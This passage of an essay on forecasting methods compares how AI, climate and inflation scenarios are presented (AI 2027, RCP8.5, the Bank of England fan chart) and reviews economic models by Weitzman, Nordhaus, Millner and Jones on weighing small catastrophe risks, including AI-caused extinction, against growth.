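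The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of its work. It argues that AI is a case of deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that more data or calculation can't remove this uncertainty. Leaving out likelihoods is reasonable for testing policies, because an official can check whether the benefits system could cope with mass unemployment without knowing how likely mass unemployment is. But an official who has to divide a budget between that danger and others does need to know how likely it is.

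The Office also breaks its own rule. It says that AI will likely work more autonomously by 2030, and that adoption will be rapid and extensive "in most futures". Counting futures amounts to giving each scenario equal weight, although the experts chose the original five for their variety. Probabilities for the five scenarios would be hard to define, because the Office says that the real future may mix several of them or move from one to another. The three trajectories overlap much less, so forecasters could give probabilities for those.

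*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also has five scenarios, which differ in how fast AI improves and whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop it. Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off each have two endings. Plateau can end in "A bright winter", where cheap and useful AI spreads after investors lose interest, or in "Decentralised mayhem", where criminals use freely available models for a wave of cyberattacks. A single scale from pessimistic to optimistic can't show that slow progress can turn out well or badly. CFG names no central case and says that "there is no business-as-usual scenario".

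The five scenarios are based on nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast and whether the US and Chinese governments race each other. The questions have 512 possible sets of answers. CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories with 20 experts. It considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think through each future rather than ask which was more probable.

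Two details in CFG's account of its method show what this costs:

- CFG left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Anyone who judged the danger by counting the scenarios with misuse would overestimate it.
- CFG estimated how AI would score in each scenario on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research skills. For the end of 2025, its figure for Take-off was 1.21. That was also the median forecast on Metaculus, so on this measure the most extreme scenario began as the crowd's central expectation.

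The second comparison covers a single test, less than a year ahead, before the scenarios had much time to diverge. Still, a reader seeing five scenarios that ran from Plateau to Take-off would naturally have placed Take-off far out in the tail.

| Set | Cases | What varies | Central case | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas Fed | Four lines | Growth in output per head | In effect, the 2.1% line | None, but "little evidence" for the extremes |
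| Government Office for Science | Five scenarios on three trajectories | Six uncertainties, grouped by speed of progress | None, though one trajectory continues current trends | Outside the scope |
| CFG | Five scenarios with two endings each | Speed and concentration of development | None | Considered and rejected |

Forecasters can also avoid a false pairing of optimistic and pessimistic cases by ordering scenarios by the size of the change. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), writing for the Anthropic Institute, model modest, substantial and extreme change in the US economy by 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme case, it does almost half of today's cognitive work, and the economy grows by 15% a year. The three cases are very unevenly spaced, and their labels don't classify any of them as good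 or bad.

The best defence of leaving out probabilities comes from military planning. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. It recommends choosing AI scenarios that are plausible, serious and demanding, and deciding in advance what evidence would prompt a rethink, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. It also warns against planning around comfortable futures just because they seem probable. This approach works well for contingency plans, which are cheap compared with the disasters they address. It is less helpful for expensive precautions, because planners have to judge whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

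### AI 2027

Readers tend to treat a single detailed story as the forecast, which is the opposite of the problem with a set of five. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known example in AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the project and led the work. In the story, AI coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, leading to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by early 2028. Most of the economy is automated by about 2029, and if the AI's goals are wrong, it could turn on humanity as early as 2030.

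Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the story, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on Astral Codex Ten by one of its writers. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had later medians. The post suggests treating the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that reality would move faster only about one time in five.

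A forecaster's most likely year can come well before her median when her distribution has a long tail of late dates. *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought, gives Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028 and his median 2030, with a 10th percentile of 2027 and a 90th some time after 2050. He saw only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by his most likely year. Ord argues that a median of "4 years" would also mislead, because most people would take it to mean between three and five.

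Adding details makes a story less likely still. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to choose the most likely option for big questions such as government involvement, and then had to fill in many details that were each unlikely. He thought the specific goals they gave their AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. A story with ten independent details, each 60% likely, has a 0.6% chance of being right about all of them, even if no other story is more likely.

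A scenario written as a story can also move too fast because of how its writer adds up time. Suppose the path to superintelligence has four consecutive steps, and the time each takes is lognormal with a median of one year and a sigma of 1. Each step's most likely length is then 0.37 years, so a story that gives every step its most likely length lasts about a year and a half. But the most likely total is about four years, and the median total is more than five, because at least one of the four steps will very probably run late. Any writer who asks "what would most likely happen next?" at each step risks this error, though *AI 2027* may avoid it because it had separate forecasts for its dates.

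Newspapers treated 2027 as a confident prediction. When Kokotajlo's median moved to the end of 2030, the *Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, the AI Futures Project replied that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and starting from 2027 added a year that did not reflect new evidence. The team accepted part of the blame, since it had not published its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Having the year in the title also made readers more likely to remember 2027 than any footnote about percentiles.

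The forecasts then reversed direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was at about 65% of the story's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the team moved its dates slightly earlier again.

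Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their AI forecasts on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. By this they mean AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

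The date is therefore now close to being the team's central forecast, which the press had wrongly assumed it was in 2025. This shift shows that the fast scenario was worth publishing, and that a scenario's place in the distribution can change faster than its reputation. The team's full distributions were no more reliable. Less than three months before the November update, even its most aggressive model gave under a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's figures implied.

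### Climate scenarios and the fight over probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, grouped into four storylines about how the world might develop without climate policy. The team, led by the systems analyst Nebojsa Nakicenovic, chose an even number of storylines partly so that nobody would take one for the central case, and it gave no probabilities. In 2001 the IPCC used the scenarios to project warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100.

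Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that year that policymakers needed to know whether 5.8°C was a remote possibility or a serious prospect. If experts refused to tell them, he argued, people would make up their own probabilities, most likely by treating all the scenarios as equally probable. Arnulf Grübler and Nakicenovic replied in the same journal that probabilities in natural science come from repeated observations, and that no such observations exist for the choices of future societies. In their view, a scenario describes what would follow if people chose a certain path, and attaching a probability to it would present an expert's opinion as a measurement.

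Schneider's prediction about readers came true within months, when Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a probability range for warming in *Science*, treating the IPCC's emissions scenarios as equally likely. Their 90% range was 1.7°C to 4.9°C. The calculation was useful, but its equal weights came from how the IPCC team had divided the future into scenarios, much as survey respondents in partition experiments start from the list they are given.

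Nakicenovic's point still holds for a government deciding whether to cut emissions, which can't use a probability that already assumes what it will decide. The argument is weaker for someone whose own choices hardly affect the outcome, such as an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall in a small country. She has to guess what the rest of the world will do, and a forecaster who has studied the question can probably guess better. Likewise, a large AI developer or the US government partly determines which AI scenario happens, while a pension fund has little influence over it.

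#### How the highest pathway became "business as usual"

The next generation of climate scenarios, published in 2011, had four pathways, named after the extra energy that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100, in watts per square metre: 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5. The highest, RCP8.5, was at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios in the research literature, but many studies and news reports called it "business as usual". The mistake was easy to make because the lowest pathway needed strict climate policy and the highest needed none, so the two made a neat contrast between action and inaction.

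In a 2020 *Nature* commentary, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called it misleading to label the RCP8.5 emissions pathway "business as usual". RCP8.5 generally requires coal use to grow fivefold by the end of the century and leads to nearly 5°C of warming, whereas they thought existing policies pointed to about 3°C. They wanted researchers to keep using the pathway but describe it as an unlikely worst case. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* because its total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the real ones and it remained useful for planning to mid-century. The pathway is also useful in climate models because the effects of strong warming are easier to separate from natural variation.

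Both sides could be right about RCP8.5, because a pathway can match the first 15 years and still be implausible for the last 50. The scenarios for the next generation of climate models no longer include emissions that high, which their designers consider implausible. RCP8.5 and *AI 2027* were both fairly extreme cases worked out in detail, and readers who saw no percentile on them took them for central cases. The misreading of RCP8.5 lasted longer and did more damage, because thousands of studies of floods, crops and disease used the pathway, and critics could then dismiss their results as alarmist.

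#### Low-likelihood, high-impact storylines

The IPCC's 2021 report kept its ordinary ranges and added a few separate storylines for extreme outcomes. With very high emissions, it projected a likely rise in sea level of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, where "likely" means at least a two-in-three chance. The median was 0.77 metres, so the range extends somewhat further above the median than below it. The IPCC added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists don't understand ice sheet collapse well enough. The main graph shows this storyline as a dashed line well above the shaded range.

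The IPCC's "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes are the best of the climate formats for a heavy or unknown tail. The extreme case has a physical cause that readers can look up and dispute, and they are unlikely to confuse it with the base case. The IPCC added no equally extreme good outcome, because there is no known mechanism by which the sea would fall by a metre. The format's weakness is its name, since the IPCC's glossary also includes outcomes whose probability is "not well known". A coastal planner can accept a one-in-10,000 chance but can't do much with a chance that nobody will estimate. Economists have long disagreed about how heavily such outcomes should count in a cost calculation. The report also still gave no probabilities for its emissions scenarios, although it noted that researchers now considered the likelihood of the highest ones low.

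### The Bank of England's fan chart

In February 1996 the Bank of England began to publish its inflation forecast as a fan chart, which shows past inflation as a line and future inflation as shaded probability bands that widen with time. The darkest band covers the most likely 10% of outcomes. Each pair of lighter bands adds another 10%, until the fan covers 90%.

To let the fan lean to one side, the Bank used a *two-piece normal* distribution. This is two halves of different bell curves, joined at the most likely value. If the lower half has a spread of *s*₁ and the upper half a spread of *s*₂, then

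mean = mode + 0.8 × (s₂ − s₁),

and the chance of ending up above the mode is s₂ / (s₁ + s₂). The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which has set UK interest rates since 1997, had to agree on the most likely path, the overall uncertainty and the gap between the mean and the mode. It called the last of these the balance of risks. The overall uncertainty started from past forecast errors, which the Committee could then adjust.

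Suppose the Committee thinks that inflation will most likely be 2%, with a spread of 1 point below that and 2 points above. The mean is 2.8%, the median is about 2.6%, and inflation has a two-in-three chance of exceeding 2%. The 10th and 90th percentiles are about 1.0% and 4.9%. Publishing only the most likely path would hide most of this information, and publishing 1%, 2% and 3% as the three cases would hide all of it. None of the AI or climate scenario sets described above gives readers as much information about skew.

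The chart's bands cover the most likely outcomes, so when the forecast is skewed, the chances of falling above and below a band are unequal. In the example, the 90% range runs from about 0.4% to 5.3%, and inflation has a 6.7% chance of ending above it and a 3.3% chance of ending below. This is easy to misread, because most published 90% ranges leave 5% on each side. The econometrician Kenneth Wallis criticized this design in 1999 and recommended bands built around the median, with equal chances on each side.

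A skewed fan chart can still have thin tails. In the example, the formula gives inflation of 10% or more a chance of about one in 24,000. UK inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far outside the fan charts the Bank had published in early 2021. The Bank didn't claim that the formula was reliable that far out, and its notes said only that inflation could fall anywhere outside the shaded area on the remaining 10 occasions in 100. This was honest, but it gave readers no probabilities within the part of the distribution that mattered most in 2022.

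After that surge the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report recommended abolishing the fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, told people little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and got little public attention. He also wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and to publish alternative scenarios, which could show how interest rates might respond if the economy took a different course. A fan chart can show that inflation could be 5%, but not why. A company deciding on a loan needs to know why, because the Bank would react differently to an oil shock than to a wage spiral.

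The Bank accepted the review's recommendations and has moved towards scenarios. In late 2024 the Committee discussed three cases for how quickly inflationary pressure would fade, and it used the middle one for its forecast. In May 2025 it published two illustrative scenarios alongside its central projection, one in which cautious households and firms spent less and inflation was lower, and another in which wages and prices kept rising faster than expected and inflation was higher.

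After one of the longest experiments with publishing a skew, the Bank has thus returned to a base case with a scenario on either side. The new scenarios can explain what the fan chart could not, such as why inflation might stay high and what the Bank might do about it. But readers who understood the fan chart could see which way the Committee thought the risks leaned and by how much, and they can't get that from two illustrative scenarios without probabilities.

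## Whether a small chance of catastrophe dominates the calculation

Even when a forecaster publishes the full skew of her beliefs, a decision-maker still has to decide how much a small chance of a terrible outcome should count. Economists approach this with a *utility function*, a formula for how much good a given level of consumption does a person. The usual formula has one main parameter, *relative risk aversion*, written gamma. When gamma is 0, every extra dollar does the same amount of good. When gamma is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. When gamma is 2, it does a quarter as much good for that person. Economists who study catastrophes often use a gamma of about 2.

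### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that a small chance of disaster can swamp everything else in such a calculation. The argument, which Weitzman called the "dismal theorem", has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how much consumption will grow or shrink over the next two centuries. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with an unknown standard deviation.
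2. Forecasters learn about the standard deviation from a limited number of observations, which stand for scientific and economic studies. They start with no opinion about its size.
3. However many studies they read, they can't rule out a very large standard deviation. When they average over all the possible values, their forecast looks like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails. Statisticians call this a Student-t distribution.
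4. If gamma is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption nears zero, and it eventually falls faster than the probabilities shrink. The expected loss therefore has no finite bound.

The formal theorem is about a closely related quantity, the amount of consumption people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. That amount grows without limit for any gamma above 0.

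The third step barely changes the middle of the forecast but greatly changes the tails. A forecaster who knew the standard deviation would put the chance that the logarithm of consumption ends up at least six standard deviations below its centre at about one in a billion. If she had estimated the standard deviation from ten observations, she would put the chance at about one in 15,000.

A simple example shows where the infinity comes from. If gamma is 2 and consumption is *c*, utility falls short of its ceiling by 1/*c*. Suppose median future consumption is 1 and the logarithm of consumption has a standard deviation of 1. If the forecaster knows that standard deviation, the average shortfall is 1.65. If she has estimated it from ten observations, the average is infinite, but only because of extremely low levels of consumption. As consumption falls below about a third of the median, each lower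 level adds less to the average, until consumption reaches about 1/22,000 of the median. Below that point, each lower level adds more. With only three observations, the turning point is at 5% of the median. More observations move the turning point to lower consumption but never remove it.

Nobody could live on 1/22,000 of today's consumption, and Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He set a minimum level of consumption, which he called D for "death", and derived it from how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of dying. If they value a life at 100 times a year's consumption and gamma is 2, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. As the value placed on a life rises without limit, so does the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption, and nobody knows what value to use for the survival of civilisation.

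In the toy example, lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% raises the average shortfall from 3.5 to 7.6 with three observations, but only from 1.96 to 2.03 with ten. The assumed worst case therefore matters most when people have little evidence, and they have very little about advanced AI.

### How fat the tail has to be

A simpler version of the problem drops the learning and assumes a power law. Suppose the chance that consumption ends up below *x* falls as *x* to the power of *k*. If gamma is above 1, expected utility is finite only when

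k > gamma − 1.

The reason is the same as for the doubling bands of a power law. Each time consumption halves, the outcome becomes 2^*k* times rarer and the loss 2^(gamma − 1) times larger. With gamma = 3 and *k* = 1, each band is half as likely as the one before but four times as bad, so its contribution to the expected loss doubles and the total is infinite. With *k* = 3, each band is an eighth as likely, so its contribution halves and the total is finite.

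Barro and Jin's estimate of 4.16 for the tail of economic disasters corresponds to *k*, because they measured the ratio of normal to disaster consumption. Expected utility would then be finite for any gamma below 5.16, or below 3.66 at the lower end of their confidence interval. Under Weitzman's own forecast, expected utility is not finite for any gamma above 1. That forecast is a power law in the logarithm of consumption, so the chance of consumption below *x* falls more slowly than any power of *x* as *x* approaches zero.

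In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the climate economist William Nordhaus used this simpler version to question how often the theorem applies. He looked at changes in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods and by more than half in 1.1%. He estimated an exponent of 4.22 for falls of more than about 15%. For falls of more than 70%, it was 2.36, so expected utility would be finite for any gamma below 3.36. Nordhaus took 3 as a representative exponent, which means gamma would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply. He thought this was higher than people's behaviour normally suggests.

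The evidence is weakest for the worst disasters. The estimated exponent *k* is 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75 that Nordhaus admits is too small because his ten-year periods overlap. The deepest falls all come from Liberia. If *k* were two standard errors lower, at 0.86, expected utility would be infinite even with a gamma of 2. Other countries can still send food and loans during a national disaster, so national disasters may understate the tail of a global one.

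### Objections and Weitzman's answer

Nordhaus also objected to the utility function. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance that it will hit the Earth is one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept small risks of catastrophe when prevention would be extremely expensive. In Nordhaus's view, a realistic utility function would make near-zero consumption extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

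A second objection was that scientists know more than Weitzman's forecasters do. Ice cores covering 400,000 years show how closely temperature and carbon dioxide moved together, and Nordhaus used them to put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A limit like this can remove the infinity from the calculation.

Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing can stop the very worst asteroids, their contribution to the expected loss may be infinite without affecting any decision. To find out whether a tail matters for a decision, he suggested repeating the analysis with rarer events included. Planners who keep buildings 100 metres from a fault because of a once-in-100-years earthquake could also consider once-in-1,000-years and once-in-10,000-years earthquakes. They can stop if the best distance levels off, but if it keeps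 growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the tail dominates. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case where the tail dominates in this way, but he listed "robotic enslavement" among the events that people should watch for.

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, replied that infinity was "a side show" and that the real trouble was how heavily the answer depends on assumptions nobody can check. He compared a bell curve and a power law for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The bell curve gives warming of 10°C or more a chance of 7 in 10 million, while the power law gives it 1.4%, 20,000 times as high. Scenarios built from the median and the 85th percentile would be identical for both.

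A fat tail of temperatures matters only if high temperatures do great harm. In the standard formula that Weitzman criticized, 10°C of warming reduces output by 19%. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year for 200 years, people would end up 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to growth of 1.9% a year. With this formula, extreme warming would hardly affect the calculation, however likely it was.

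Weitzman also argued that someone who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean toward the policy that suits the fat-tailed one, because ignoring a fat tail that exists does far more harm than insuring against one that doesn't. He compared this to a homeowner who wouldn't toss a coin to choose between two equally credible advisers when one of them says that complete fire insurance is unnecessary.

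This gives the direction in which to lean, but not how far. In one rough calculation, Weitzman multiplied a one-in-20 chance of 10°C of warming by the value of a life, about 200 years of income, and found that each person should be willing to pay ten years' income to avoid it. He called the figure "extraordinarily nonrobust". Tetlock and colleagues raised the difficulty that the same reasoning would favour anyone with a frightening enough story. Weitzman's answer was to compare possible catastrophes. He named several others, including pandemics and "runaway rogue computers", and thought that each might deserve its own crude estimate.

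### Whether a catastrophe is infinitely bad

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted the criticisms into three groups and found only the third convincing.

The first group says that the theorem is irrelevant to choosing a policy. An infinite price for the first guaranteed unit of future consumption only means that people should set something aside. Once they have guaranteed the future a modest amount, consumption can't fall to zero and the price becomes finite. Millner accepted the mathematics but doubted that anyone could guarantee consumption centuries ahead. Cutting emissions makes the worst outcomes less likely but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the chance that warming exceeds *T* degrees falls as 1/*T*, as in a well-known model of the climate, and consumption falls as 1/*T*², as in Nordhaus's model. The chance that consumption is below *x* is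 then proportional to the square root of *x* when *x* is small, so *k* is 0.5, and expected utility is finite only if gamma is below 1.5. With a steeper estimate of the damage, gamma would have to be below 1.15.

The second group says that the tails are not fat. For example, the oceans warm slowly, which may limit how hot the world can get by any given date. Millner replied that a limit on temperature is not enough to keep a small chance of catastrophe from dominating if consumption reaches zero at some temperature within that limit. In the usual formulas, consumption stays above zero even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood.

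The third group rejects the utility function. If utility has a lower limit, expected utility is always finite. Then, for any two policies that aren't exactly tied, there is a probability threshold below which changing what happens in an event can't reverse their ranking. But that threshold may be extremely small if the lower limit is extremely low, so a limit alone doesn't justify ignoring a one-in-1,000 risk.

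Choosing the limit is an ethical problem. In one of Millner's examples, social welfare has no lower limit even though every individual's utility does, because a tiny number of extremely risk-averse people dominate the total. Weitzman's formula implicitly counts only the average utility of whoever is alive, so it treats ten starving survivors and ten billion starving people as equally bad. Millner prefers to multiply the number of people by how far their average utility exceeds a chosen threshold. Since few people can live on almost nothing, this gives little weight to consumption near zero, and the total will usually be finite.

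### Growth against extinction

If extinction is a very large but finite loss, economists can weigh it against AI's potential benefits. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, does this in two papers. In one, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone, and calculates how long a society should run it.

Suppose utility is zero for the dead, and an AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times yearly consumption per person. Running the AI for another year then carries an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's consumption. It also raises consumption by 10%, so society should continue. As people get richer, they value a year of life at more and more years of consumption. Once it is worth ten, the expected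 loss equals the gain and they should stop.

| Gamma | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With a gamma of 1, the best policy is to accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. But if the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be 12% from the start, and society should never turn the AI on, even with a gamma of 1. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the result is mainly useful for showing how sharply the best policy depends on gamma and the risk.

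### A toy sum

A simpler gamble, not from Jones's paper, shows the role of gamma more clearly. Suppose people can take a one-off risk of extinction in return for a guaranteed tenfold rise in consumption. As in Jones's model, today's consumption is 1, death has a utility of 0 and life today has a utility of 6. On this scale, a 1% rise in consumption from today's level adds about 0.01 units of utility.

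With log utility, a tenfold rise takes utility from 6 to 6 + ln 10, which is 8.30. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times 8.30 is more than 6, so the highest acceptable risk is

1 − 6 / 8.30 = 28%.

With a gamma of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c* and rises from 6 to 6.9, so the highest acceptable risk is 13%. With a gamma of 3, utility rises from 6 to 6.495, and the highest acceptable risk is 8%. The table also shows results for other increases in consumption and for a gamma of 0, which represents people who value consumption linearly.

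| Rise in consumption | Gamma 0 | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 14% | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Tenfold | 60% | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| Thousandfold | 99% | 54% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 14% | 8% |

When gamma is 2, utility can never exceed 7, so unlimited wealth would add at most 1 to today's level of 6, while extinction would remove all 6. An optimistic scenario in which people become a thousand times richer therefore justifies only slightly more risk than one in which they become ten times richer.

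Losses don't level off in this way. Halving consumption lowers utility from 6 to 5, a loss as large as the gain from unlimited wealth. A 90% fall lowers utility to −3, which is worse than death under this formula. This result probably reflects how the formula behaves near zero consumption more than it reflects poverty, and it is the flaw that Nordhaus complained about. But the comparison between halving and unlimited wealth doesn't depend on such extremes. If a forecaster's optimistic case is a doubling of consumption and her pessimistic case is a halving, the two are equally far from the base case as ratios, but the loss in utility is twice the gain.

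### Adding ordinary growth and longer lives

Jones makes the gamble more realistic in a second model. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate may also halve. Society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest acceptable risk.

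| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If AI doesn't lengthen lives, people with a gamma of 2 or 3 are more cautious here than in the toy calculation, because they would have become much richer without AI. With a gamma of 2, accounting for that growth halves the largest risk worth taking for infinite consumption, from 14% to 7%.

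These cutoffs are close to the probabilities of AI-caused extinction that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament. If AI brings 10% growth but does not lengthen lives, someone with a gamma of 3 should refuse the gamble at the AI experts' median of 3% and accept it at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Someone with a gamma of 2 should accept it at either probability. A pessimistic case set at the 10th percentile would not show the difference between the two forecasts, even though that difference reverses the first person's decision.

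Jones notes that the model doesn't allow a society to delay AI until it is safer, or to spend money making it safer. He also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and for them the acceptable risks would be lower.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

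*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that AI is coming and considers how much to spend on making it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's output per person, about $85,000. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, this could justify spending 5% to 10% of income each year, provided the spending works. By comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

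In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over the next ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would achieve half of that reduction. The example also assumes that gamma is 2 and that people care only about their own lives. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, the best figure is 8.3%. Jones also drew the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other assumptions at random from wide ranges. Spending at least 1% of output was worthwhile in most cases, and the best share averaged more than 8%.

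The spending is large because a life is worth about 180 times a year's consumption, so avoiding even a 1% chance of losing it is worth nearly two years' consumption. This result doesn't depend on infinite losses or a fat tail. Very small risks don't dominate the calculation. In the main example, Jones's formula implies that the best spending is zero if the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2050 was 0.03%, far below that level. The AI experts' median was 1.1%, or roughly 0.4% per decade, which would justify spending between 5% and 6% of output.

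The weakest part of the case is the assumption about how well spending works. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a given amount of money removes, and Jones assumed that spending a year's output would remove anywhere from 0% to 99% of the removable risk. If the money achieves nothing, the best amount to spend is zero, however likely the catastrophe is. However, the main example leaves out future generations, and including them would raise the estimate of how much to spend.

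### When the upside keeps growing

The results for a gamma of 2 or 3 all depend on the gains from wealth levelling off. They do level off for one person, who can enjoy only so much. But someone who cares about the total number of good lives may think that twice the resources could support twice as many. That person values resources linearly, as in the first column of the toy sum, and has good reason to care about the upper tail.

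People who agree on every probability in a forecast can still disagree about whether uncertainty over the size of the gain justifies accepting more extinction risk. Suppose that, if humanity survives, consumption will be multiplied by a lognormal factor with a median of 10 and a sigma of 2. Compared with a sure tenfold rise, this uncertainty raises the highest acceptable extinction risk from 60% to 92% for someone with a gamma of 0, because the mean factor is 74. It lowers that limit from 13% to 4% for someone with a gamma of 2, because the distribution includes a 12% chance that people will end up poorer than today. For someone with log utility, the limit stays at 28%.

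Linear value doesn't always favour the gamble, because extinction would also destroy whatever humanity could have achieved later. In another toy example, suppose humanity could last a million years and would become just as rich without the gamble, only a century later. Hurrying then gains 100 good years out of a million, so it is worth an extinction risk of at most 0.01%. The gamble looks much better if this is humanity's only chance of great wealth. Jones finds a similar effect even when gamma is above 1. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people give more weight to the distant future. He links this to the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

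Longer lives are a better argument for accepting risk than greater wealth, because the argument doesn't require the value of money to be linear. The utility of extra wealth levels off, but extra years of life are in the same units as the years that extinction would take away. In one of Jones's examples, someone who values all generations equally would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to double everyone's lifespan, and up to 75% to quadruple it.

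In Jones's main model, caring more about the future can make people less cautious. If consumption becomes infinite, the death rate halves and people discount the future very little, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even with a gamma of 3. The figure is so high partly because the model holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever.

The case for speed also depends on what people could gain by waiting. With a death rate of 1% a year, about 10% of the people alive today would die during a ten-year delay. Suppose that AI would give the survivors very long lives. Someone who cares only about people already alive should then accept the delay if it cuts the extinction risk from 20% to 5%, but not if it only cuts it to 15%. Someone who gives equal weight to people in many future generations should accept the delay in both cases.

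## Choosing weights and presentation when stakes are uneven

Delaying AI, speeding it up and spending money on safety each change both a small risk of disaster and ordinary gains. Decision-makers need a rule for trading one against the other, and forecasters need to publish the numbers that the rule uses.

### Two policies

Suppose a government has to choose between a fast and a cautious AI policy. The outcomes below are in units of welfare, and *L* is the loss in a disaster.

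| Policy | Disaster | Ordinary outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2% chance of losing L | 78% chance of gaining 10 | 20% chance of gaining 100 |
| Cautious | 0.5% chance of losing L | 94.5% chance of gaining 6 | 5% chance of gaining 60 |

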